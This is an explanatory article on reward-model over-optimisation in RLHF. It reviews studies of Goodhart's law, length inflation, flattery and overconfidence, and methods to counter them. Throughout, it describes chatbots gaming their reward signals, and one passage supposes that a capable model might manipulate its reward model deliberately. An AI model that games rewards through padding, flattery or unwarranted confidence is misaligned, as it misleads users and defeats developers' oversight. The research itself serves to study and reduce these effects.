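*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, uses answer length to illustrate the same problem. It also reports that very long answers, where short ones would be better, were a real issue in other experiments with the InstructGPT setup. Smaller models may be more prone to this. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), a follow-up on DPO and similar methods, found that models with less capacity extrapolated more strongly from simple features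 such as length.

### Goodhart's law and over-optimisation

A reward model is useful because answers with high scores are usually good. Training then searches for high scores, and some of the answers it finds will score well for other reasons. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who was writing about monetary policy. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

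In RLHF the result is called over-optimisation, where the score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure levels off or falls. Lambert, in *Over Optimization*, distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones of the same kind. An over-optimised chatbot also gets higher scores on new questions, but those scores no longer measure the quality the developer wanted.

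Gao and colleagues measured the effect in 2022. In place of human judges, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels, and then optimised a language model against these smaller models.

The gold score at first rose and then fell, even as the smaller model's score went on rising. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gold scores closely fitted these curves:

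$$\text{best-of-}N:\; d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad \text{RLHF}:\; d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The constant a describes the early gain and b the later loss. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = a/2b and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using results up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

Larger reward models and more data both delayed the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. A penalty for distance from the starting model didn't improve the gold score reached at any given distance, and worked much like stopping training early. The researchers warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

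Gao and colleagues distinguish several reasons for the gap between score and quality, the simplest of which is noise. If half of the variance in the scores is random error, choosing an answer that scores 2 points above the mean improves quality by only 1 point on average. This calculation has the same form as the breeder's equation, with the reliable share of the variance in place of heritability. But this kind of noise only shrinks the gains and can't turn them into losses. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data, such as the 500-word answers in the example above.

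Another reason is that length can get credit that belongs to substance, so training can add words without adding information. A more capable model might also manipulate its reward model deliberately. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this, and cautioned that their curves might not hold for models that could.

Later work has filled in parts of this picture:

- The 2024 study of DPO and similar methods found over-optimisation there too, although these methods use no separate reward model. The RLHF curve also fitted its results, with GPT-4's verdicts as the measure of quality.
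- Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that a distance penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not rare enough. A language model could then earn a huge average reward from a few absurdly overrated answers, while staying close to the base model and being no more useful. The two reward models they tested seemed to be light-tailed, which is reassuring. However, their guarantee for light tails also requires errors unrelated to true quality, and they doubt that this holds in practice.
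- Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. They concluded that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of either the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Their formula fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons very well.

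The result of Aouad and colleagues implies that collecting more comparisons raises the achievable gain, but slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles the logarithm of their number, which raises the achievable gain by only about 41%. Developers can also use the result to decide when to stop, since pushing the KL divergence much beyond that logarithm brings no further gain and risks over-optimisation.

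But more data can't remove a preference that raters really have. Gao and colleagues, like Aouad and colleagues, treated the gold model's ratings as the truth. If that model rated flattering answers higher, an increase in flattery from 20% to 94% would count as an improvement in their experiments. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out the gap between what raters choose and what people want. In the worked example, the reward model matches the raters' preferences exactly, and the chatbot still ends up flattering almost everyone.

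### Repeated rounds of training

Developers often collect new preferences and train again, so the effect of a slight preference can compound. In the worked example at β = 1, the first round raises flattery from 20% to 27%. If each later round starts from the latest model and measures distance from it, and raters still prefer flattery 60% of the time, flattery rises to 36%, 46%, 56% and 65% over the next four rounds. Five rounds at β = 1 have the same effect as one round at β = 5.

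If each round instead starts from the original base model, flattery returns to 27% every time. The raters' bias is just as strong, but it doesn't accumulate. Whether exaggeration escalates can therefore depend on a technical choice unrelated to the raters.

Collecting new preferences can also show the point past which raters like more of a trait less. Once the chatbot writes 400-word answers, raters who want 300 words will start choosing the shorter ones, and the next reward model can learn from those choices. Gao and colleagues predicted that splitting the same total distance into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would raise the final gold score by an amount proportional to log k. They had not tested this, and they expected the formula to fail if the rounds became too short.

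Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds of training with small models. In each round, a gold model with 7 billion parameters compared new answers to 1,000 instructions. In the first round, the gold score collapsed once the language model had moved far enough from its starting point. Over later rounds, the reward models matched the gold model more closely and over-optimisation shrank, though some remained after the fourth round. Most methods gained little after the third.

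Starting each round from the original model, with a reward model trained on all the data so far, worked best. When Wolf and colleagues carried the language model over between rounds, it failed to recover from early over-optimisation, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Averaging the old and new models' parameters helped but didn't fix the worst runs. This remedy of starting again is mostly available to AI developers, because a breeder can't go back to the original dogs unless someone has kept an old line going.

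### When a model judges itself

Wolf and colleagues kept the same gold model throughout, but when a chatbot judges its own answers, the judge changes along with the answers. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a simple version in which the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the current model gives it. With this reward and β = 1 in the exponential formula, each round of training squares every answer's probability, then rescales the results to total 100%. If a question has two possible answers with probabilities of 60% and 40%, the more likely one rises to 69% after one round, 84% after two and 96% after three. Its growth stops when it has almost all the probability.

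In practice, developers ask the model to grade its answers against written criteria. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* did this with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. The model scored four answers to each question on a five-point scale, and the researchers used DPO to train it on its own preferences. Before this training, its answers to a standard set of test questions had an average length of 1,092 (probably in characters). The average rose 42% to 1,552 after one round and another 64% to 2,552 after two, so growth was speeding up when the experiment ended.

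Some of the extra length may have been useful. GPT-4 preferred the later versions, as did the researchers in a small blind test, and the model's grades agreed slightly better with human rankings after each round. The researchers noted that length might account for part of the improvement. Two increases in a row suggest escalation, but they can't show where the growth would have ended.

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) calls the lengthening an explosion and attributes it to the judge's bias towards long answers. The researchers used a smaller model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. For each training pair, they chose the shortest answer with nearly the highest grade as the winner and the longest answer with nearly the lowest grade as the loser. With this rule, answers averaged 1,949, 2,001, 2,064 and 2,003 characters over four rounds. Without it in the fourth round, they averaged 2,212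 characters, 7% more than in the third. That is a much smaller jump than in the earlier experiment, perhaps because the Llama 3 model already wrote answers of about 1,900 characters at the start.

The judge's preference for high grades also grew. This project trained the model to judge better by having it compare pairs of its own verdicts and learn from the ones it preferred. At first it preferred the verdict with the higher grade 63% of the time. After one round of training, it did so 98% of the time. The average grade rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5 within two rounds, and the researchers then stopped training the judge. With most answers close to full marks, the grades had become less useful for telling good answers from better ones.

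## Does preference judging make answers longer?

Nobody seems to have measured the winners and losers of a dog-show class. For chatbots that comparison is easy, because every preference record contains both answers and the verdict. Researchers had noticed before 2023 that RLHF lengthened answers, but most of them dismissed it as a quirk of the training algorithm. Singhal and colleagues then studied it closely, using models with 7 billion parameters and three collections of preferences:

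- WebGPT contains human raters' choices between answers to general questions.
- Stack contains pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. The answer with more upvotes counts as the winner.
- RLCD contains pairs of replies that a model wrote, one in response to a prompt asking for a helpful reply and the other to a prompt asking for an unhelpful one. The helpful reply counts as the winner.

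The table gives their main results. Lengths are in tokens, the pieces of text that a language model writes one at a time. Each is about three quarters of an English word.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Pairs the reward model judged correctly | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation of reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
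| Average length before RLHF | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after RLHF | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

RLHF lengthened the answers in all three cases. The Stack figure probably understates the growth, because the experimenters cut answers off at 256 tokens and the trained model's average was right at that limit.

Only WebGPT records which of two answers raters chose, and it shows the weakest preference for longer answers. In RLCD, nobody chose between answers, so the link with length there reflects how a model writes when prompted to be helpful.

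### From a weak preference to a strong correlation

Raters chose the longer answer only 55.7% of the time, but the reward model trained on their choices produced scores that follow length closely. The correlation of 0.72 means that length accounts for about half of the variation in the scores (0.72 squared is 0.52). It measures how consistently the score follows length, not how much each extra word raises the score. Raters had many other reasons for their choices, but if a reward model can't learn them, most of what remains in its scores is length. This reward model failed to learn most of them, and was only about six percentage points more accurate than the rule "pick the longer answer".

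Singhal and colleagues found more evidence for this by tracking the training pairs over several passes of reward-model training. For most pairs, the model's scores for the two answers stayed nearly equal, so it was learning little from them. The scores moved far apart for a small number of easy pairs, and in most of those the longer answer had won. When the model scored the wrong answer much higher, that answer was usually the longer one. A larger reward model, with 13 billion parameters, was only slightly more accurate.

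In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in preference data from Anthropic. The winning answer was longer in 58% of the pairs and shorter in 40%. Their reward model picked the winner 80% of the time when it was longer, but only 59% of the time when it was shorter. The model's score rose almost linearly with length for short answers, rose more slowly for medium ones, and varied erratically for long ones. Length should therefore grow more slowly once answers are already long, although an erratic score could still favour some very long answers by chance.

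Reward models that grade each step of reasoning, rather than whole answers, also have a strong length bias, according to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey.

### How much of the gain was length?

Answers might get longer during training only because they get better. To test this, Singhal and colleagues grouped answers by length, in 20-token ranges, and compared the rewards before and after training within each group. If training had improved the answers in ways unrelated to length, the trained model's 100-token answers should score higher than the base model's answers of the same length.

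On WebGPT, the average reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 within groups of answers of similar length, which gives the 2% in the table. That share was much higher on Stack, probably because the base model's answers were already near the length limit, so training had to raise the reward in other ways.

This comparison was shaky for WebGPT and Stack, since few answers from before and after training had similar lengths. The researchers therefore tripled the penalty for distance from the base model (β of about 8 instead of 25) and repeated the comparison. The shares were then 15% for WebGPT, 57% for Stack and 19% for RLCD. The heavier penalty also held the average length on WebGPT to 120 tokens, which fits the theory that length grows with optimisation pressure, but it barely changed length on Stack and RLCD.

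The next experiment dropped the learned preferences altogether. The researchers trained models on a reward that depended only on length:

$$\text{reward} = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}}{\text{target}} - 1\right|$$

With WebGPT's target of 156 tokens, an answer of 156 tokens scores 1, and answers of 78 or 234 tokens both score 0.5. For comparison, they also drew eight answers from the unchanged base model and kept the longest. Simulated annotators then compared the answers from each method with ordinary answers from the base model. The table shows how often each method won, with its average length in brackets:

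| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF with the learned reward | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| RLHF with the length-only reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Longest of eight base-model answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The length-only reward did about as well as the learned reward. On WebGPT, the learned reward added 112 more tokens than the length-only reward and won only 2 percentage points more often.

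But length alone did not explain the annotators' preferences. On WebGPT and RLCD, the longest of eight answers did no better than chance or barely better, even though it was longer than the answers from models trained on length alone. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for distance from the base model discouraged padding and repetition, so the model had to become more descriptive to reach the target length. When they removed the penalty, the length-only answers on WebGPT and RLCD grew to more than 160 tokens and won only 53% and 51% of the time. With the penalty in place, a model that has to write more may therefore include more useful material.

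Their sample answers show both outcomes. When asked why adults don't roll out of bed, the base model gave one sentence about muscle memory. The trained model wrote a long paragraph that mentioned medical conditions and concluded that it was mostly a matter of choice and comfort. When asked which of four mixtures a magnet could separate, the base model chose paper cups and plastic cups. The trained model correctly chose iron nails and aluminium nails, then discussed the other options for several sentences.

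### A doubling in 2026

The models in those experiments are now old, but Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) found in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* that better reward models had not solved the problem. They trained two models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, using a recent reward model and questions from Arena's users.

They trained the model with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning. The model writes a group of answers to each question, in this case eight. Training then makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. The size of each adjustment depends on the distance between the answer's score and the average, divided by the spread of scores in the group.

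On Arena-Hard, where a judge model scores answers to difficult user requests, the larger model's score rose from 77.2 to 90.6 and the average length of its answers doubled from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. Length rose steadily throughout the 400 training steps without levelling off.

The researchers then repeated the training with a reward that shrinks slightly as an answer gets longer:

$$\text{rescaled reward} = \frac{\text{reward}}{1 + \alpha \times \dfrac{\text{length}}{\text{average length in the group}}}$$

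This time the score reached 92.8 with answers averaging 1,178 tokens. The model had gained slightly more without lengthening its answers at all, so the extra 1,172 tokens in the ordinary run were unnecessary for the gain. During the run, length first increased and later fell back. Because the formula multiplies the reward and doesn't subtract from it, a bad answer gains little by being short. (Subtracting a penalty can have worse side effects.)

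For chat, Li and colleagues set α to only 0.00133, so an answer twice the average length loses about 0.13% of its reward compared with one of average length. This small adjustment can still matter because GRPO divides by the spread of scores, which magnifies small differences when all eight answers score about the same. The adjustment's size also suggests that much of the extra length in the ordinary run added very little reward.

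The smaller model gives the clearest evidence of exaggeration. Ordinary training raised its Arena-Hard score from 66.6 to 85.8. But on AlpacaEval, its score fell from 40.1 to 33.9 while its answers grew from 737 to 1,993 tokens. With the rescaled reward, its AlpacaEval score rose to 44.1, with answers of 859 tokens. The two tests probably disagree about ordinary training because AlpacaEval's score corrects for length and the Arena-Hard score does not. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) credits this correction with raising AlpacaEval's agreement with Arena's human votes from 0.94 to 0.98. Still, models judged the answers on both tests, and no one checked whether human readers preferred the shorter ones.

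### Do longer answers say more?

Judges may choose longer answers because those answers explain more. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) reviews several relevant studies. Hu and colleagues concluded in 2024 that longer answers win with model judges mainly because they contain more information. That would make some of the growth in length legitimate.

By contrast, other studies in the same review found cases where longer answers tended to be worse. Chiang and Lee gave models arithmetic questions that already contained the answer. Models trained with RLHF still produced long calculations, which sometimes introduced errors. When GPT-4 judged the results, it tended to prefer long answers even when they were wrong and a shorter one was right. Zhang and colleagues found that models often write more when they are uncertain, and that their wordy answers are often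 less accurate than their concise ones.

Another way to separate length from information is to add words without adding content. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) did this with school maths problems in *One Bias After Another*. Each problem had a correct answer of about 171 words, an incorrect one of about 184, and a padded version of the correct answer of about 477. A reward model without length bias should prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one just as often when the correct answer is padded.

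None of the five reward models tested passed. An older one favoured the padded answers, although it was no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones at their normal lengths. Several newer ones penalised padding, sometimes so strongly that they preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Their developers had chosen the training data to remove any preference for wordiness, and had apparently overcorrected.

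Li and colleagues used one of those five reward models, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, when their chat answers doubled in length. So efforts to remove wordiness from the training data did not prevent the growth. This is probably because padding a maths solution adds only words, while a chatbot can lengthen an answer with further points, examples and caveats. A reward model may count these as substance even when the user didn't need them.

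### How long should an answer be?

The best length also depends on the question. In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) contrast requests for a simple explanation, where people tend to prefer detail, with narrow questions such as what makes garlic spicy. They also found that the link between a reply's length and its human ratings differed across Reddit forums on academia, cooking, baking and legal advice.

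A reward model that gives the same bonus for length everywhere will therefore lengthen some answers that ought to stay short. To avoid this, Bu and colleagues built a reward model with separate scores for quality and length, and a third component that reads the question and decides how much the length score should count. They used the WebGPT data again, with a different base model, and got these average lengths:

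- The base model's answers averaged 198 tokens.
- After training with an ordinary reward model they averaged 261.
- After training with the adaptive reward model they averaged 228.

GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the 261-token answers to the base model's by 50% to 16%, with the rest tied. It preferred the 228-token answers to the 261-token ones by 37% to 28%. This suggests that the base model's answers were too short and that ordinary training lengthened them about twice as much as it should have. Model judges tend to favour long answers, so a win for the shorter ones is more convincing than the reverse would have been. However, the trained models may also have differed in ways unrelated to length.

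The accuracy figures from the same study are harder to interpret. The ordinary reward model picked the wrong answer in 64% of the pairs the researchers classed as length-neutral, but in only 19% of those they classed as length-sensitive. They sorted the pairs by comparing the lengths of the winning and losing answers, without independently judging what each question called for, so these figures mostly confirm that the reward model followed length.

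Bu and colleagues also report that, in their preliminary experiments, training produced excess length with only some models and datasets. Researchers trying to fix overlong answers will naturally choose cases where the problem occurs, so published averages probably overstate how much a typical training run lengthens answers.

### Length from the training formula

Some of the growth in length may come from how the training algorithm uses preferences. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) explains how this can happen in DPO, which widens the gap in log-probability between winning and losing answers. An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so longer answers have more terms to adjust. Making every token 1% more probable raises the sum by about 1 for a 100-token answer and by about 3 for a 300-token answer. Long winners therefore influence the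 model more than short ones.

This effect occurs only if longer answers already win more often. If they lost as often as they won, training would push long answers down as strongly as it pushed them up. So DPO's formula can amplify a preference for length but can't create one. A variant called SimPO counters the amplification by using the average log-probability per token instead of the total.

DPO lengthened answers on all three of Singhal and colleagues' datasets. The average length rose from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 248 on Stack and from 59 to 68 on RLCD. All three increases were smaller than with RLHF, so on these data DPO's formula did not lengthen answers more than a separate reward model did.

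GRPO's standard formula has a different flaw that doesn't depend on judges. It divides each answer's effect on the model by the answer's length. Suppose the model writes two wrong answers, one of 100 tokens and one of 1,000, and both get the same bad score. Training pushes down each token of the long answer only a tenth as hard as each token of the short one, so the model learns less firmly to avoid long wrong answers. Among right answers, the same division favours short ones. *Beyond Passing Tests*, a 2026 review of research on AI-written code, quotes a finding by Liu and colleagues that the formula "artificially increases response length (especially for incorrect outputs)".

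Mathematics is a good test because a program can replace the judge. When Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model this way, its output on one standard test grew from 3,994 to 5,006 tokens, including its working, while its accuracy stayed at 92.1%. On a much harder test, its output shrank from 13,213 to 11,079 tokens and its accuracy rose. Training cut off anything beyond 16,384 tokens, which may have discouraged the longest attempts. Li and colleagues attribute the growth to extra working that slightly improves the chance of a correct result. The version of GRPO's formula they give doesn't include the division by length.

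Text can also get longer without training. *Beyond Passing Tests* describes an experiment in which AI agents repeatedly extended their own programs. The code became wordier in most runs. Instructions to write good code made it less wordy at the start but did not slow the increase.

So preference judging isn't the only cause of long answers, but changing the preferences used in RLHF can be enough to stop answers from getting longer. Singhal and colleagues trained one reward model on judgements of harmlessness, where a short refusal is often the safest answer. Its scores fell slightly with length (a correlation of about −0.3), and RLHF with it didn't lengthen answers. They also removed pairs from the Stack data until longer and shorter answers won equally often. After RLHF on the balanced data, answers averaged 148 tokens, against 203 for the base model and 257 after ordinary RLHF. The simulated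 annotators preferred these shorter answers to the ordinary RLHF ones 57% of the time.

The same remedy worked less well on other datasets. On RLCD, the reward still correlated with length at 0.62 after balancing, and RLHF still lengthened answers, from 59 to 82 tokens. On WebGPT, balancing left the reward model barely more accurate than chance.

### Answers from released chatbots

Developers of commercial chatbots can notice long answers and correct them, so laboratory experiments may not describe the products people use. Borisov and colleagues tested 76 released models on 304 prompts that need only a very short reply. Some were factual questions, some asked for a single line of code, and some were so vague that the best reply was a brief request for clarification. The researchers wrote the shortest sufficient reply to each prompt and counted how many extra characters each model produced.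 They then averaged each model's median excess across the three kinds of prompt.

GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, had the fewest extra characters, at 23. GPT-4 had 51, and GPT-5.2, from late 2025, had 87. When asked for the largest planet in the solar system, GPT-3.5 Turbo replied only "Jupiter", while Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 all added facts about the planet's size.

The wider data barely support this apparent steady growth. Across the 57 models with known release dates, excess length had a correlation of only 0.21 with date. Release date therefore explains about 4% of the variation, and a correlation that small could easily arise by chance in a sample this size. The results also varied with the kind of prompt. GPT-5 added a median of 8.5 characters to factual answers, compared with 36 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-5.2 was fairly brief on factual questions and code, but added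 190 characters when the prompt was vague.

OpenAI had trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on human preferences too, so such training doesn't always make a chatbot wordy on simple questions. The newer models also differ from it in size, training data and purpose, and any of these could affect length. Testing with short prompts may miss the growth that matters most, since the doubling in the Qwen3 experiment occurred on difficult requests whose answers were already long.

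Product settings also affect length. Lantern, summarising a 2026 study of content moderation, reports that ChatGPT's answers averaged 2,752 characters on its website but 1,389 through the programming interface for developers. Gemini's answers were shorter on the website, at 1,746 characters against 2,333. A company can thus make a chatbot's answers much longer or shorter after training. Borisov and colleagues tested only the programming interface.

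## Does preference judging make answers more confident?

Counting words settles which of two answers is longer. Confidence is harder to pin down, because the word can refer to three things:

1. An assertive tone. "It's definitely Canberra" sounds surer than "I think it's Canberra".
2. A stated probability. If a user asks how sure it is, a chatbot may reply "90%".
3. Calibration, which means being right as often as one claims. A well-calibrated chatbot gets nine in ten of its "90%" answers right.

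A chatbot can become more confident and less overconfident at the same time. Suppose it states 85% confidence on average and gets 70% of its answers right. After training, it states 95% and gets 90% right, so the gap between its confidence and its accuracy has shrunk from 15 percentage points to 5.

To measure calibration, researchers usually group answers by confidence and find the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of right answers. The calibration error is the average gap, weighted by group size. If 600 answers at 90% confidence are right 70% of the time, and 400 answers at 60% confidence are right 55% of the time, the gaps are 0.20 and 0.05, and the calibration error is 0.14.

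Many studies calculate this error from token probabilities, which measure how likely the language model was to write each piece of its answer. Users don't normally see these probabilities, so the probabilities can rise without making an answer sound more confident.

### Errors that raters miss

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, used hidden instructions to make five language models more or less assertive. The models summarised news articles, described products and explained how to do things. One instruction asked for authoritative, persuasive answers and another for cautious, uncertain ones. Paid raters, who couldn't see the instructions, marked which answers contained factual errors. The researchers then checked a sample of 300 answers themselves. The table shows how often each group found a factual error, leaving out refusals:

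| Hidden instruction | Raters | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Raters found errors more than half as often as the researchers did in cautious answers, but less than a tenth as often in assertive ones. The raters' instructions had told them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The gap is large, although the researchers checked only about 60 answers in each of five styles and did not regard their own checks as strictly unbiased.

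Other raters scored the answers for quality from 1 to 5, and a third group scored them for assertiveness. The two scores had a correlation of 0.68. The cause is unclear, since raters may like assertive answers or may find answers they already like more assertive. The third group was also told to rate how "assertive and persuasive" each answer was. Better answers are naturally more persuasive, so some of the correlation may come from that wording.

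The hidden instructions are a better test of cause. Answers written to be assertive got slightly higher quality scores than ordinary ones, and answers written to be cautious got the lowest. But these raters scored each answer rather than choosing between answers, so this is only indirect evidence about preference judging.

### Trust without accuracy

Removing a hedge from an answer can increase readers' trust about as much as replacing it with an expression of certainty. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) showed 25 people hard questions about capital cities, each with the opening words of a chatbot's answer, and asked them to decide whether to rely on the answer or look it up. The participants relied on about 90% of answers with an emphatic opening such as "I'm certain it's", about 90% of plain statements, and about 10% of answers with a hedge such as "I'm not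 sure".

People also trust longer answers more. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 179 people to estimate the chance that a chatbot's answer was right. Some answers came with only a phrase such as "I am sure", some with a short explanation and some with a long one. People gave higher estimates when the explanation was longer, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one right answer and one wrong one, they would rate the right one higher 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with no explanation, compared with 50% for guessing. Raters who want the more trustworthy answer may therefore choose the longer one, so part of length bias could be a preference for apparent confidence.

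The 2026 study *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* reports a similar result from a different task. In it, 28 people tried to predict how a model would answer follow-up questions. Reading the model's explanations raised their confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61% to 63%.

Hedges are useful when they are accurate. In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, people rated an answer as less likely to be right when it included "I am not sure". When the researchers kept only the cases where the wording matched the model's token probabilities, people's estimates were more accurate and better separated right answers from wrong ones.

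Zhou and colleagues also tested misleading wording in a 50-round trivia game, where players decided each round whether to rely on a chatbot. Five of the first 20 answers were emphatic but wrong in one version, and hedged but right in another. The misplaced hedges did more harm at first. Players who saw them decided correctly 66% of the time in those rounds, compared with 76% for players who saw misplaced emphasis. Once the wording became reliable, players who had seen misplaced hedges recovered to 98%, but those who had seen misplaced emphasis reached only 86%. Each version had just 25 players, but the result suggests that overconfident answers can keep misleading people after the wording improves.

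### The cost of a hedge

Zhou and colleagues searched four collections of preferences, including WebGPT, and found no sign that raters favour emphatic phrases, which appeared in 2.72% of winning answers and 2.95% of losing ones. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of winners and 5.02% of losers. In direct comparisons, hedged answers won about 9% less often than plain ones, and plain answers also did slightly better than emphatic ones.

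Raters seem to mildly dislike hedging but not to favour emphasis. Since readers treat plain statements as confident, this still favours answers that seem sure. But hedged answers may also lose because they are more often wrong. When the researchers asked nine chatbots to express their certainty on multiple-choice questions, 53% of the emphatic answers were right, compared with 32% of the hedged ones. The preference data don't show how much raters dislike hedging itself and how much they dislike wrong answers.

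A reward model trained on these collections had a much stronger preference than the raters did. When Zhou and colleagues gave it stock phrases in reply to questions about capitals, plain statements scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the difference of 5.89 between plain and hedged statements means that the plain one should win more than 99% of the time. The same gap between model and raters appeared with length on WebGPT. However, short stock phrases are unlike most of the text these models learn from, so the stock-phrase test may overstate how much a hedge lowers the score of a normal answer.

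Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested stated confidence in a similar way. They added a high confidence score (7 to 10) to one copy of an answer and a low score (0 to 3) to another. The reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the copy with the high score, even when the answer had lost its original comparison. A low score would be more appropriate for many of those answers. Preference datasets rarely contain such scores, so the reward models had probably extrapolated from other kinds of wording.

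### Tone after training

Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2 Chat, which Meta had trained with RLHF, gave more assertive answers than Cohere's Command model at the same level of rated quality. They called this evidence preliminary. The two models had different base models and training data, and Cohere had also used preference scores to fine-tune Command. Llama 2 Chat's answers weren't always assertive. Its answer to a question about how to make sloe gin included a warning that this might be illegal and advice against trying without proper knowledge, while Command just gave a recipe.

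Zhou and colleagues made a closer comparison, using three versions of OpenAI's GPT-3. The raw version and the version tuned to follow instructions hedged more often than they used emphatic phrases, while the RLHF version did the opposite. This is the best evidence that preference training changes tone, because it separates RLHF from the earlier instruction tuning. But the comparison covers one old family of models, and the researchers had prompted them to express certainty. Without such a prompt, chatbots in the same study rarely used either kind of phrase.

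### Stated confidence after training

Leng and colleagues compared existing models before and after preference training and found that the trained ones gave mostly high confidence scores, while the earlier versions gave a wider range. They also ran RLHF themselves and concluded that it worsened calibration, but their figures don't fully support this. Ordinary RLHF lowered the calibration error of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 in nine of twelve comparisons, generally because accuracy improved. The error changed little for a Mistral model.

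In a variation on this experiment, some training questions asked the model how confident it was, so the reward model also scored the stated confidence. The questions in ordinary RLHF did not ask this. The table shows Llama 3's results on a test of common sense. The last column gives the model's average stated confidence, calculated by adding its calibration error to its accuracy, which works if the model is overconfident throughout.

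| | Accuracy | Calibration error | Implied confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 72% | 0.21 | 93% |
| After ordinary RLHF | 76% | 0.17 | 94% |
| After RLHF with confidence questions | 77% | 0.22 | nearly 100% |

Stated confidence barely changed under ordinary RLHF, but rose almost to the maximum when the reward model could score it. The same calculation for the Mistral model gives a smaller rise, from 94% to 95%. A reward model's bias towards high confidence may therefore have little effect unless training lets it score the confidence that the language model states.

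This may help explain the clearest contrary result. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters on ordinary requests, using a recent reward model. They repeated the run four times and then tested the results on trivia questions. Average stated confidence was 81% before training and 80% after, calibration error went from 0.26 to 0.25, and accuracy stayed at 56%. (Stated confidence did rise when they added a penalty for length.)

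The result is good evidence that preference training doesn't automatically make a chatbot state higher probabilities. It is weaker evidence about heavier training. The runs lasted only 600 steps, and the average answer grew only from 192 to 204 tokens, so a similar test of length would have found almost nothing. The starting model, which Meta had already tuned to follow instructions, was overconfident by about 25 percentage points before the runs began. The researchers also note that an assertive tone is different from a stated probability, and they did not measure tone.

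### Near-certain errors

Token probabilities change much more, but much of the change may have causes other than preference judging. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five raw language models with their released chat versions on about 22,000 factual questions. It counted an answer as near-certain if its tokens had an average probability of at least 95%. The chat versions gave 10 to 35 times as many near-certain wrong answers as the raw models.

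The tuned models also gave more near-certain right answers. For Llama 3.1, these rose from 1,406 to 4,996, while near-certain errors rose from 38 to 596. The share of its near-certain answers that were right therefore fell from 97% to 89%. For the smaller Qwen3 model, the share fell from 97% to 74%. Both models became less well calibrated, though by less than the increase in near-certain errors alone would suggest.

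The released versions had gone through instruction tuning as well as preference training, so Huang and colleagues also tested DPO separately. After one pass through the preference data, a tuned Mistral model's near-certain errors had risen only from 1,615 to 1,630. After eight passes through the same data, they had reached 2,409 and accuracy had fallen. DPO had no such effect on a Qwen3 model. The researchers attribute the increase to DPO's formula, which rewards widening the gap between winner and loser however wide it already is.

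Answers can become more confident even when raters' tastes play no part. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compared different ways of training a small Qwen3 model on the same data. Ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers kept the model well calibrated, while DPO and reinforcement learning made its calibration worse. For DPO, the preferred answers were correct and the rejected ones were wrong or blank, so no rater had favoured a confident tone.

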